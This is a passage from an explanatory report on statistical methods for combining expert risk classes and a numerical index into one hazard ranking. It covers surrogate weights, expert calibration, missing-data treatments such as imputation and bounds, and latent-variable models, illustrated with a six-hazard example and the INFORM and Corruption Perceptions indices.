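With many sources and inconsistent answers, the fitted weights can put two sources in the opposite order to the one the person gave. To address this, Faramondi, Oliva and Bozóki (2020), in *Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations*, first look for the order that violates as few of the stated preferences as possible, counting strong preferences more heavily, and then fit weights that respect that order. Their method also works when some comparisons are missing, as long as the remaining ones link all the items. With only two sources, there is just one comparison, so there can be no inconsistency to reveal a careless answer.

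How people are asked can also affect the weights. *Using pairwise comparisons to determine consumer preferences in hotel selection* (2024) compared direct ratings of six criteria with pairwise comparisons of them. The same two criteria came top under both methods, but the one that came last in the average direct ratings came third in the pairwise comparisons. Neither average ranking matched many respondents' own rankings, so a single set of group weights may describe few of the group's members.

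### Turning an order of sources into weights

People often find it easier to say which source deserves more weight than to say how much more. Several formulas turn such an order into numbers. The best known, rank-order centroid weights, gives the source in place k out of n the weight

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

Rank-order centroid weights are the centre of all the sets of weights that fit a given ranking of the sources. With two sources, the most extreme sets are (1, 0), where only the first source counts, and (0.5, 0.5), where both count equally. Their average is (0.75, 0.25). With three sources, the extremes are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their average is (0.611, 0.278, 0.111). Using these weights therefore means treating every set consistent with the ranking as equally likely.

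Other formulas calculate weights more directly from the sources' ranks. For three sources, rank-sum weights are proportional to 3, 2 and 1, and rank-reciprocal weights to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Sum-reciprocal weights combine the two formulas.

| Formula | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| sum reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 |
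| rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

With two sources, all of these formulas except the centroid give weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The choice of formula does not change the order of hazards A to D on the full scale. The order is A, B, C, D if the panel comes first and B, A, D, C if the index comes first.

The formulas matter more when there are many sources. Barron and Barrett (1996) compared three of them in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* and found centroid weights the most accurate. Roberts and Goodwin (2002) note in *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* that centroid weights had been recommended as a substitute for swing weights.

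A different formula did better in later simulations. In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) drew a set of "true" weights and used them to find the best of several options. They then applied each formula using only the order of those weights, and counted a hit if it led to the same best option. The table shows the percentage of hits, averaged over several ways of drawing the true weights.

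| Criteria and options | Centroid | Rank sum | Sum reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| 6 of each | 82.4 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| 9 of each | 80.0 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| 12 of each | 78.4 | 79.7 | 81.0 |

These differences are small, but all of these formulas do much better than equal weights. In a related run with nine criteria and nine options, equal weights found the best option in 47–59% of cases, against 76–84% for sum-reciprocal weights. This may understate how well equal weights work for ranking risks, because sources that measure the same risk should often agree, and the weights matter less when they do.

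Simulations like these also depend heavily on how the computer draws the true weights, as Danielson and Ekenberg (2016) point out in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*. People might divide a fixed total among the criteria, or they might give each criterion as many points as they like and divide by the total later. The fixed total tends to produce more uneven weights. With nine criteria, centroid weights score 83.7% if people divide a fixed total but 76.2% if they award points freely, while rank-sum weights rise from 76.0% to 87.3%. Sum-reciprocal weights stay between 81% and 83%, which is the main argument for them, since nobody knows which method a particular person uses.

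A better test compares the formulas with weights that people gave in real decisions. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) did this for eight methods. Sum-reciprocal weights came closest on average, and making each weight 0.716 times the one above it did just as well on three of the four measures. Centroid weights did relatively poorly. This is fairly good evidence that the centroid formula gives the top source too much weight, though the weights people choose may not make a ranking more accurate.

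It can also help to ask how much more important each source is than the next. When Lakmayer and Danielson added this information to the sum-reciprocal formula, its hit rate rose from 79.7% to 83.1% with nine criteria. The same information lowered the rank-reciprocal formula's hit rate from 75.7% to 64.6%.

### Weights from correlations

Some analysts derive weights from the data instead of asking people for them. A common tool is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of sources that varies most from item to item. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of methods for balancing datasets, includes an example in which each criterion's weight is proportional to its loading, the strength of its link to that combination.

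This method is of little use for two standardised sources. It gives them equal weights if they are positively correlated, however strong the correlation is, and gives one of them a negative weight if they are negatively correlated. Across hazards A to D, the correlation between the evenly spaced class codes and the index is −0.12, so the method would subtract one source from the other and rank the hazards by the difference.

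With three or more sources, weighting by the first principal component gives more weight to sources that agree, whatever the reason for their agreement. Suppose two panels share most of their members and have a correlation of 0.9, while an independent index has a correlation of 0.3 with each. This method gives each panel 39% of the weight and the index 22%. The CRITIC method instead gives more weight to sources that vary a lot and correlate little with the others. If all three vary equally, it gives each panel 27% and the index 47%.

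The two methods give different results because a low correlation can mean either that the index contains information the panels lack or that it is full of errors. Telling these apart requires knowing how the sources were made, not just how they correlate. Paruolo and colleagues add that weights from principal components are hard to interpret and explain, and they mention a market regulation index whose developers replaced such weights with something simpler.

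### Weights from past performance

If the sources are supposed to measure the same thing, the obvious way to weight them is by how accurate they have been. Roger Cooke's classical model does this for experts who give probabilities. Along with the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

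These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern. If s is the share of true answers in each range and p is the expected share, the analyst calculates

I = sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

With N questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

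Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and the numbers of true values in the four ranges are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then I is 0.044 and the calibration score is 0.83. For a second expert, the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside the two middle ranges, which should have contained nine. This expert is badly overconfident, with an I of 0.75 and a score of 0.0018.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over the plausible values. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and falls to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds while information scores usually vary much less, so a high information score can't make up for poor calibration.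 If the overconfident expert's information score is 2 and the other's is 1, the overconfident expert still gets only about 0.4% of the weight, even without a cut-off.

TU Delft's *Performance-based weights and the Decision Maker* uses invented data about Dutch eating habits, in which three experts have weights of 0.009, 0.417 and 0.574. Their middle estimates of the percentage of adults who would eat fruit daily by 2025 were 68, 55 and 52. The simple average is 58 and the weighted average is 53. The classical model averages the whole distributions instead of the middle estimates, but the first expert similarly has almost no influence on the result.

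The most important test of performance weights is whether they work on questions that were not used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke took 33 studies and repeatedly split their calibration questions, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Their calibration was worse, but they scored higher overall because they gave much narrower distributions. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights. The result is also less decisive than 26 out of 33 suggests, because Cooke invented the method and designed its weights to maximise this same measure.

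The panel in the six-hazard example can't be scored this way because it gave classes without probabilities. An expert who calls a hazard "high" might be 51% sure or 99% sure, so there is no stated probability to compare with the results. If the classes have numerical boundaries, an analyst can count how often the expert picked the right one. But this count treats a mistake the same however sure the expert was, and an expert could score well by always choosing the most common class. Asking for a probability for each class would solve this problem, as long as there are similar hazards whose true level is known. For rare catastrophes there may be very few, and an expert who is well calibrated on ordinary accidents might not be on catastrophes.

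The index doesn't include probabilities, so analysts would have to estimate its error before scoring it. A statistical model can instead estimate the size of each source's errors and give more weight to the more precise sources.

### Stated weight and actual influence

A source's weight doesn't show how much the final ranking depends on it. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who scores staff equally on publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications explain 78% of the variance in the total and the others less than 2% each. Standardising the scores fixes this but leaves a second problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of them explains 66% of the variance in the total, and publications only 23%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because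 correlated scores explain some of the same variance.)

Real indices have the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence by the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. The 2009 Human Development Index had four components covering health, education and income. Their stated weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but their influence ranged only from 78% to 84%. The components were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 index of sustainability, two components had equal weights of 2/7, yet one accounted for around two thirds of the variance and the other for a tenth or less. The less influential component was negatively correlated with other parts of the index.

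The same calculation works for hazards A to D, but four items are only enough for an illustration. With equal weights on the full scale, the panel explains 70% of the variance in the combined score and the index 19%, mainly because the class codes are more spread out than the index values. Converting both to z-scores would equalise their influence but also put B first.

Neither result is necessarily wrong. If a decision-maker has thought carefully about the exchange rate and considers one class worth 33 index points, the panel should have more influence when the hazards differ more on its scale. The problem arises when someone announces equal weights and readers assume this means equal influence. Developers can't always fix this by adjusting the weights. In four of the five indices for which Paruolo and colleagues tried, matching influence to stated importance would have required negative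 weights. It is better to publish both the weights and the influence so that readers can see the difference.

### How far one source can offset another

In a weighted sum, a low value on one source can fully offset a high value on another. A weighted geometric mean limits this by multiplying the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. With equal weights, a hazard that scores 0.9 on one source and 0.1 on the other gets 0.5 from the weighted sum, the same as a hazard that scores 0.5 on both. The geometric mean gives the first hazard 0.3 and the second 0.5.

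The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that high income could not so easily make up for poor health. In a risk ranking, a low score means safety, so a geometric mean gives a lower score than an arithmetic mean would to a hazard rated high by one source and low by another. A cautious person might expect the opposite. If "low" is coded as 0, a hazard rated low gets a combined score of 0 even if its index is 95.

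A cautious analyst can subtract each risk score from one to get a safety score, take the geometric mean of the safety scores, and subtract the result from one. A hazard with risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then gets 0.7 and ranks above one with 0.5 on both. But if "critical" is coded as 1, every critical hazard gets the maximum combined score, regardless of its index value.

For hazards A to D, the geometric mean with equal weights gives the same order as the weighted sum, but A's lead over B shrinks from 0.042 to 0.011. The geometric mean also depends on where each scale's zero is. Setting each scale to its observed range would give both C and D a score of 0, because C has the lowest index value and D the lowest class.

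How the sources are combined should depend on what each one measures. If one measures probability and the other severity, multiplying makes sense, because a harm that can't happen poses no risk. If both measure the same overall risk, a large disagreement probably means that one of them is wrong, and multiplying would amount to trusting the lower figure, so a weighted sum is the better default. Danielson also describes methods that use thresholds or vetoes to stop a good score from offsetting a bad one. A panel could adopt a simple version by reviewing any hazard rated near the top of either source's scale, whatever its combined score.

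## What happens to items the index does not cover?

The weighted sum has so far left out hazards E and F, which have no index value. An analyst can drop them, fill in a number, or work out the rankings for every value the index could have given. Depending on that choice, F ranks first, ranks fourth or disappears from the list, even though the evidence is the same. The best choice depends mostly on why the value is missing.

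### Three kinds of blank

An empty cell can mean that nobody has measured the item, that the measurement doesn't apply to it, or that somebody measured it and kept the result private. All three look the same in a spreadsheet. *Handling missing data*, the UK Health Security Agency's guidance for its statisticians, therefore advises them to find out how much is missing, and why, as soon as the data arrive.

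The INFORM Risk Index, which scores 191 countries on their risk of a humanitarian crisis, has many blanks of the "does not apply" kind. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, found that five of its variables had figures for fewer than half the countries. For three of these, exposure to Ebola, Lassa fever and Marburg virus, the figures are missing because the populations are not at risk, so the developers enter zero. This seems right, since a country where Lassa fever doesn't occur has no exposure to it. Zero would be wrong if the measurement made no sense for the item. An earthquake, for example, has no toxicity score but can still be dangerous, so an analyst should leave toxicity out of its rating.

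Values in a single indicator can be missing for different reasons. *Imputation of missing values in the INFORM Global Risk Index* (Poljanšek, Vernaccini and colleagues, 2020) lists the reasons for the gaps in each indicator. Malaria figures are missing for countries without malaria and for some others. Filling every gap with zero would be correct for the countries without malaria but badly wrong for any that have malaria but don't count the cases, so no single rule works for the whole indicator.

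Poljanšek and colleagues also found the most gaps among small island states and autocracies such as North Korea and Eritrea. A small island may lack the staff to run surveys, while an autocratic government may choose not to publish figures it has. If a government is hiding a figure, the gap is some evidence that the figure is bad, but using that evidence requires a model of why governments withhold figures.

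### Missing at random and not at random

When a value exists but isn't in the table, statisticians ask what determined whether it went missing. The usual classification goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and missing data*, who worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that created the gaps. It has three cases:

- Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any value, recorded or not. For example, a laboratory can afford to test only four of six hazards and draws lots.
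- Values are missing at random if the gaps depend only on what the table records. For example, the laboratory tests fewer critical hazards because they are dangerous to handle, but draws lots within each class.
- Values are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, even among items that look the same on everything recorded. For example, severe floods destroy river gauges, so the missing water levels are mostly high ones.

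"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. In the laboratory example, most critical hazards might have no index value. But those without a value are no riskier, on average, than critical hazards with one, so the measured hazards in each class can stand in for the unmeasured ones. River gauges that survive a flood can't stand in for the destroyed gauges in this way, because the destroyed ones would probably have recorded higher water.

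The recorded data can show that values are not missing completely at random, for instance if blanks are much more common among critical hazards than among moderate ones. No similar check separates the other two cases. Suppose a panel has rated 100 hazards high, and an index can take only two values, 20 or 80. The table shows 45 hazards at 20, 15 at 80 and 40 blanks. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Hazards truly at 20 | Hazards truly at 80 | Chance of a blank at 20 | Chance of a blank at 80 | True average |
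|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing at random | 75 | 25 | 40% | 40% | 35 |
| missing not at random | 45 | 55 | 0% | 73% | 53 |

Both produce the same table of 45, 15 and 40, so no statistical test on that table can favour one over the other. Yet the true average is 35 under one and 53 under the other. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, warn that when analysts model the process behind the gaps, the data often leave the model's parameters poorly determined.

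The laboratory could distinguish between the two explanations by testing ten of the 40 blanks, chosen at random. If the values are missing at random, seven or eight of the ten should score 20. If the other explanation is true, all ten would score 80.

Poljanšek and colleagues classify almost all of INFORM's gaps as not missing at random, because they depend on things such as a country's size, region or income. Their usage is looser than Rubin's definition, under which the values may still be missing at random if small countries have more gaps and the table records each country's size. They also report that the European Commission's specialists on composite indices thought sorting INFORM's gaps into Rubin's types would not be meaningful and knowledge of each indicator would help more. That is sensible practical advice, but someone still has to judge whether the unmeasured items are riskier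 than measured ones that look the same, because any filled-in value depends on that judgement.

### Dropping, averaging, zeros and means

The table shows four simple treatments of hazards E and F, with equal weights and evenly spaced classes. A scores 0.775, B 0.733, C 0.533 and D 0.467 under all four.

| Treatment | Implied index, E | Implied index, F | Score, E | Score, F | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
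| drop both hazards | – | – | – | – | A, B, C, D |
| average what is available | 66.7 | 100 | 0.667 | 1.000 | F, A, B, E, C, D |
| count the index as zero | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | A, B, C, F, D, E |
| fill in the mean index | 58.75 | 58.75 | 0.627 | 0.794 | F, A, B, E, C, D |

Dropping incomplete items loses F, a critical hazard, and can remove nearly every item from a longer list. In the 2020 edition of INFORM, only 14 of the 191 countries had a value for every indicator. Dropping items may be acceptable for someone who wants the average of a large group, but the reader of a ranking wants to know about particular items.

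Averaging only an item's available values has the same effect as filling the gap with their average, so it still involves a guess about the missing value. F's only available value is its class code of 1, so F is treated as if it had an index of 100, which is 20 points above the highest measured hazard. An item with one source can also get an extreme score more easily, because no other source pulls it back towards the middle.

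Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found this kind of hidden guess in their audit of INFORM. Luxembourg has no figure for adult literacy, one of four indicators of how well a country can communicate in a crisis. The other three average 1.1 on a scale where 10 is worst, so leaving literacy out amounts to giving Luxembourg a literacy score of 1.1. That score corresponds to a literacy rate of 95%, the same as Malaysia's. They accept the method if the developers explain it clearly, but suggest that a better estimate is possible.

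Poljanšek and colleagues add that this method works only when the indicators being averaged are highly correlated. Class and index are slightly negatively correlated among hazards A to D, so F's class is a poor predictor of its missing index.

Counting a missing index as zero treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. It puts F below C, even though C is one class lower than F and has the lowest index of the four measured hazards. It also rewards anyone who withholds a bad result.

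Filling in the mean keeps F first, but its lead over A shrinks from 0.225 to 0.019 and now depends on the index of B, an unrelated hazard. If B's index were 60 instead of 80, the mean would fall to 53.75 and F would drop to second place. The mean may also be too low for E and F, since their class codes average 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the measured hazards.

A and F are in the same class, so for any class codes and any positive weights, F ranks above A exactly when F's index is above 55. In every treatment that keeps F on the list, the order of the two therefore depends on whether the index assumed for F is above or below 55.

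### Regression and multiple imputation

In regression imputation, the analyst fits a line to the hazards that have both a class and an index, then uses it to predict the index of each hazard that has only a class. The best-fitting line for A to D predicts an index of 56.25 for a critical hazard and 58.75 for a high one. F's combined score is then 0.781, which keeps it ahead of A by 0.006.

The line slopes the wrong way, because each step up in class lowers the predicted index by 2.5 points. But four hazards are too few to estimate the slope. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 64 points per class to a rise of 59. The 95% prediction interval for F's index runs from −58 to 171, wider than the whole 0–100 scale.

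Even with plenty of data, regression imputation has the drawback that it treats a prediction as if it were a measurement, so the results look more certain than they are. Multiple imputation addresses this by filling each gap several times. The analyst draws a plausible value for every gap, with random variation that reflects the uncertainty of the prediction, and repeats this to create several complete tables. Each table gives an estimate and a variance, which the analyst combines using Rubin's rules:

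- the combined estimate is the average of the separate estimates
- the within-table variance, W, is the average of the separate variances
- the between-table variance, V, is the variance of the estimates from one table to the next
- the total variance is W + (1 + 1/m) × V, where m is the number of tables

Suppose three draws for F's index are 40, 56 and 78. F's combined scores are then 0.70, 0.78 and 0.89, with an average of 0.79 and a between-table variance of 0.0091. If the score would have a standard error of 0.05 with no gaps, W is 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0025 + (4/3) × 0.0091 = 0.0146, so the standard error is 0.12. The missing index has more than doubled the standard error, but filling in a single value would have left it at 0.05.

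Four hazards with complete data are also too few for this method. If the draws for F came from the fitted line and its uncertainty, about a fifth would be below 0 or above 100. F would rank above A in 52% of draws, so the draws would barely separate the two. More draws would estimate that percentage more precisely but add no information about F. The usual forms of multiple imputation also assume that values are missing at random, so if laboratories tend to avoid testing the worst hazards, the draws will be too low.

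A large dataset doesn't fully solve these problems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which leads the scientific work on INFORM, tried to fill the index's gaps with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Poljanšek and colleagues report that the method performed well on average but badly for unusual countries, such as those in long-running crises. This is a serious weakness for a risk ranking, because unusual cases are often the ones that belong at the top. An alternative is to estimate each item's risk from whichever sources cover it, without filling in the gaps first.

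### Bounds and rank intervals

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that calculates the lowest and highest results possible across a missing value's range, so no guess is needed. F's index must be between 0 and 100, so with equal weights its score is at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 and at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00. For E, the same calculation gives 0.333 to 0.833.

These bounds show which hazards must rank above or below each other. A hazard's best possible rank is one more than the number of hazards certain to be above it. Its worst possible rank is six minus the number certain to be below it.

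| Hazard | Score | Certain to be above it | Certain to be below it | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | none | B, C, D | 1–3 |
| B | 0.733 | A | C, D | 2–4 |
| C | 0.533 | A, B | D | 3–5 |
| D | 0.467 | A, B, C, F | none | 5–6 |
| E | 0.333–0.833 | none | none | 1–6 |
| F | 0.500–1.000 | none | D | 1–5 |

The intervals hold whatever the reason for the gaps, even if values are missing not at random. However, they are calculated with the class codes and equal weights held fixed. They don't indicate which ranks are more likely, so the middle of F's interval is not a best guess at its rank.

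The gap between a hazard's lowest and highest possible score equals the weight of the missing source. Cutting the index's weight from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve this gap. That would be reasonable if the index deserved less trust, but not if the only aim were to make the answer look tidier.

Bounds also help analysts decide what to measure next. They settle the order of seven of the fifteen pairs. An index value for E would settle its order against A, B, C and D, and one for F would settle its order against A, B and C.

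### Are the bounds too wide to use?

An obvious objection is that the bounds are useless in practice. They show only that E could rank anywhere from first to sixth, which is clear without the calculation. A decision-maker who has the resources for only two investigations must choose two hazards, and filling in a mean for the missing value at least gives them a way to choose.

Wide bounds can still settle some decisions, so the complaint is only partly right. If the budget covers four investigations, they are certain to include A and B and exclude D. If it covers two, the bounds rule out C and D but leave four candidates.

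To narrow the choice further, analysts have to assume something about the missing values. Manski advises adding assumptions one at a time and showing what each one achieves, because stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Each row in the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 5–6 | 1–6 | 1–5 |
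| F's index is at least 50 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 1–6 | 1–3 |
| F's index is at least as high as E's | 1–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 2–6 | 1–2 |
| both indices are below 80 | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 4–6 | 1–2 |

With all three assumptions, A and F are certain to be the top two, so a budget for two investigations should go to them. Their order is still unknown, but it doesn't affect this decision.

Readers can now argue about each assumption separately. The only evidence that F's index is at least 50 is that A, the one measured critical hazard, scored 55. The assumption that F's index is at least as high as E's is doubtful. It relies on F being in a higher class, but A is also a class above B and its index is 25 points lower. This assumption is also unnecessary, because if F's index is at least 50 and both indices are below 80, F's score is at least 0.75 and E's is below 0.733. F therefore still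 ranks above E without it, and the last row doesn't change.

The limit of 80 is the highest measured index, and it could easily be wrong. Even if the laboratory had chosen which hazards to test at random, E or F would have a one in three chance of having the highest of the six values. A decision-maker who can't accept that chance should test E before spending the money, since E would rank in the top two only if its index were above 80.

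Filling in the mean assumes that both missing values are exactly 58.75, which is a much stronger assumption than any of these. It seems more useful only because the assumption doesn't appear in the answer.

### How established indices handle gaps

The main guide to building composite indices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the JRC. In Poljanšek and colleagues' summary of its advice, analysts who suspect that values are missing not at random must model the pattern explicitly, even though this may require ad hoc assumptions that affect the result. They also give a JRC rule of thumb that no country should lack more than 35% of the indicators and no indicator should be missing for more than 35% of the countries. The hazard index just passes, since it lacks values for two of the six hazards (33%), but hazards E and F fail because each lacks one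 of its two values (50%).

Index developers mostly choose how to handle missing data separately for each indicator. Poljanšek and colleagues reviewed five other indices and found that four did this. For example, the Global Peace Index used expert estimates, older data and alternative sources, while the Ocean Health Index used older data, zeros, regional averages and regression. The Global Innovation Index left missing values unfilled. None of the five listed multiple imputation or bounds among its methods.

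Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* scores countries from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). It draws on 13 sources and requires ratings from at least three of them for each country. A country's score is the average of its available ratings, after conversion to a common scale. Averaging only the available ratings is also what gave F a score of 1.00, but it is safer here because no score depends on a single source. A minimum number of sources would not help with the six hazards, because requiring two would drop E and F, and requiring one would change nothing.

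The index uses imputation only to put the sources on a common scale. According to Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025), which describes the previous edition, one source covers just 16 countries. A regional source might cover only countries with serious corruption and give them an average rating of 3 out of 6, where 6 is the cleanest. If analysts standardised it using its own average, a country rated 3 would appear typical of the whole world.

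To avoid this, they use regression to estimate the ratings that the source would have given to the other countries, and calculate a mean and standard deviation from the completed list. The converted score is

45 + 20 × (rating − mean) / standard deviation

If the completed list has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, a rating of 3 becomes 25 instead of 45. The estimated ratings are not included in any country's score. An error in them can shift or stretch a source's whole scale, but it can't change the order of the countries that source rated.

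Transparency International also publishes a 90% confidence interval for each score. The standard error is

√((N − n) / (N − 1)) × σ / √n

where N is the total number of sources, n is the number that cover the country, and σ is the standard deviation of that country's ratings. If σ is 10, the interval is ±8.7 points for a country with three sources and ±3.8 for one with eight. For a country with all 13 it would be zero, however much they disagreed, because the formula treats the 13 sources as the only ones that could exist. The interval also doesn't allow for the possibility that sources skip certain countries for reasons connected with corruption.

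Gaps can pass from one index to another. INFORM uses the Corruption Perceptions Index as one of its indicators, and Poljanšek and colleagues found that 11 of INFORM's 191 countries had no corruption score for any year from 2009 to 2018.

INFORM's developers fill many gaps with the most recent earlier figure. Half the values were missing from INFORM's data for 2009 to 2018, but after this and a few other simple steps, only 11% were missing from the 2020 edition. In the 2024 edition, the developers also used regional averages for 40 missing figures on undernourishment and 19 on food supply, and estimated one country's Human Development Index from its GDP. They left any values still missing out of the index's averages.

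Lagüera González and Smallenbroek conclude that the 2024 scores and risk categories are robust to several changes in method, including the imputation method. Their audit is not fully independent, since they work for the JRC, although in a different team. The result is also weak evidence about a case like F's. F lacks half of its evidence, whereas about 90% of INFORM's data points were observed, and a single gap among 74 indicators can't change a country's result much.

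INFORM also publishes a reliability index, which flags countries that are in conflict or whose scores are based on incomplete or outdated data. A related index of the severity of current crises has its own reliability index, and *INFORM Severity Index* (Poljansek, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the three components as the reliability of the data, how recent they are, and the information gap. The six-hazard ranking could similarly print "one source of two" beside E and F, so that nobody reads F's 1.00 as directly comparable with A's 0.775.

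## How can a statistical model put ratings and indices on one scale?

The methods described so far require the analyst to choose a number for each class, a weight for each source and a way to fill the gaps. A latent-variable model replaces these separate choices with a single set of assumptions about how the observations arose. The assumptions are that every hazard has a true level of risk, g, which nobody can observe directly, and that each rating or index value reflects g with some error. With enough hazards and sources, the analyst can then estimate how far apart the classes are, how large each source's errors are and how uncertain each hazard's position is.

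### One hidden level behind both kinds of data

For an index, the simplest model is a straight line with an error term:

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the index value, ε is the error, α is the index value that an average item gets, and β is the number of points that each extra unit of g adds. Suppose α is 35 and β is 25 in the six-hazard example. Subtracting 35 from any index value and dividing by 25 gives a reading of g, equal to g + ε. A's index of 55 becomes a reading of 0.8.

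A rating needs a different equation, because "high" is not a number. The ordered probit model assumes that the panel forms an impression of the hazard, again equal to g + ε, and reports which interval it falls in, where the boundaries between intervals are called cut-points. Suppose the cut-points are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 0.71. If a hazard's true level is 1.2, the panel has a 34% chance of rating it critical, 50% high, 15% moderate and 1% low.

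The analyst sees only the ratings and looks for the cut-points that make them most probable. How often the panel uses each class helps locate these cut-points. For example, the panel might rate a large, typical set of hazards as 50% low, 30% moderate, 15% high and 5% critical. If its impressions follow a normal distribution, the average impression in the four classes is −0.80, 0.40, 1.18 and 2.06 standard deviations from the mean. On a scale from 0 for low to 1 for critical, moderate is then at 0.42 and high at 0.69. In the equal-weight averages, B overtook A once the code for high passed 0.75, so A would stay ahead at 0.69.

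The model estimates how far apart the classes are, but the result depends on the assumed normal curve as well as on the experts' ratings. If a few hazards are much worse than the rest, the true gap between high and critical is larger than the model estimates. Items with both a class and an index provide a partial check, since their index values show whether critical items are as far above high ones as the curve implies.

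Individual experts may also have different cut-points. If one expert's cut-points are all 0.5 higher than the panel's, her chance of calling the same hazard critical is 13% instead of 34%. One strictness term per expert can correct for this. An expert who avoids the extreme classes needs cut-points that are further apart, so the model must estimate each of hers separately. Both corrections require each expert to have rated many items, with enough items in common to compare the experts. Neither correction is possible if the panel publishes only one agreed class per hazard, as the panel in the example does.

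### What the data can determine

The units of g are arbitrary. The model would fit the data equally well with every g doubled and every β halved, or with every g raised by one and the α's lowered to match. Analysts therefore usually fix the average of g at 0 and its standard deviation at 1.

Estimating the size of each source's errors is harder. If σ² is the variance of a source's error, then 1/(1 + σ²) is the share of the variation in its readings that comes from g, known as its reliability. When errors are independent, the correlation between two sources equals the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A correlation of 0.6 could mean that both have a reliability of 0.6, or that one has 0.9 and the other 0.4. With three sources there are three correlations and three unknowns. The reliability of the first source is

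(correlation of 1 and 2) × (correlation of 1 and 3) / (correlation of 2 and 3)

If these correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the three sources have reliabilities of 0.75, 0.48 and 0.33, and precisions (1/σ²) of 3, 0.92 and 0.5. Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido-Lobatón (1999) explain in *Aggregating Governance Indicators* that a model of this kind needs at least three sources that cover a representative set of items. The calculation also requires independent errors, because two sources that share errors would look more precise than they are.

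The six hazards have only two sources, and the correlation between them is −0.12 across the four hazards that both cover, so no model could estimate the precisions from this table. The precisions would have to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier study in which the same panel and index covered many hazards.

### From precision to weights

Once the precisions are known, the weights follow. A value of g is plausible if it is close to the average of 0 and close to the sources' readings, with precise readings counting for more. If x(k) is source k's reading and σ²(k) its error variance, the most plausible g is the one that minimises

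g² + Σ (x(k) − g)² / σ²(k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted sum of the readings, Σ w(k) x(k), with weights

w(k) = σ⁻²(k) / (1 + Σσ⁻²)

and a standard error of

(1 + Σσ⁻²)^(−1/2)

Both sums cover only the sources that have a value for the item. The 1 is the precision of the analyst's prior belief that a typical item is near the average.

Suppose the panel has a precision of 2 and the index a precision of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses a fixed reading for each class (1.2 for critical, 0.4 for high and −0.4 for moderate) in place of a fitted ordered probit.

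| Hazard | Panel reading | Index reading | Estimate of g | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.4 | none | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| F | 1.2 | none | 0.80 | 0.58 |

For A, the estimate is (2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.80. For F, it is (2 × 1.2) / (1 + 2) = 0.80. The two tie, but F's standard error is larger because F has one fewer source. F's missing index did not have to be filled in, but the model implies a value of 35 + 25 × 0.80 = 55, the value at which F and A tied in the earlier comparisons. As with multiple imputation, this estimate will be too low if laboratories avoid testing the worst hazards.

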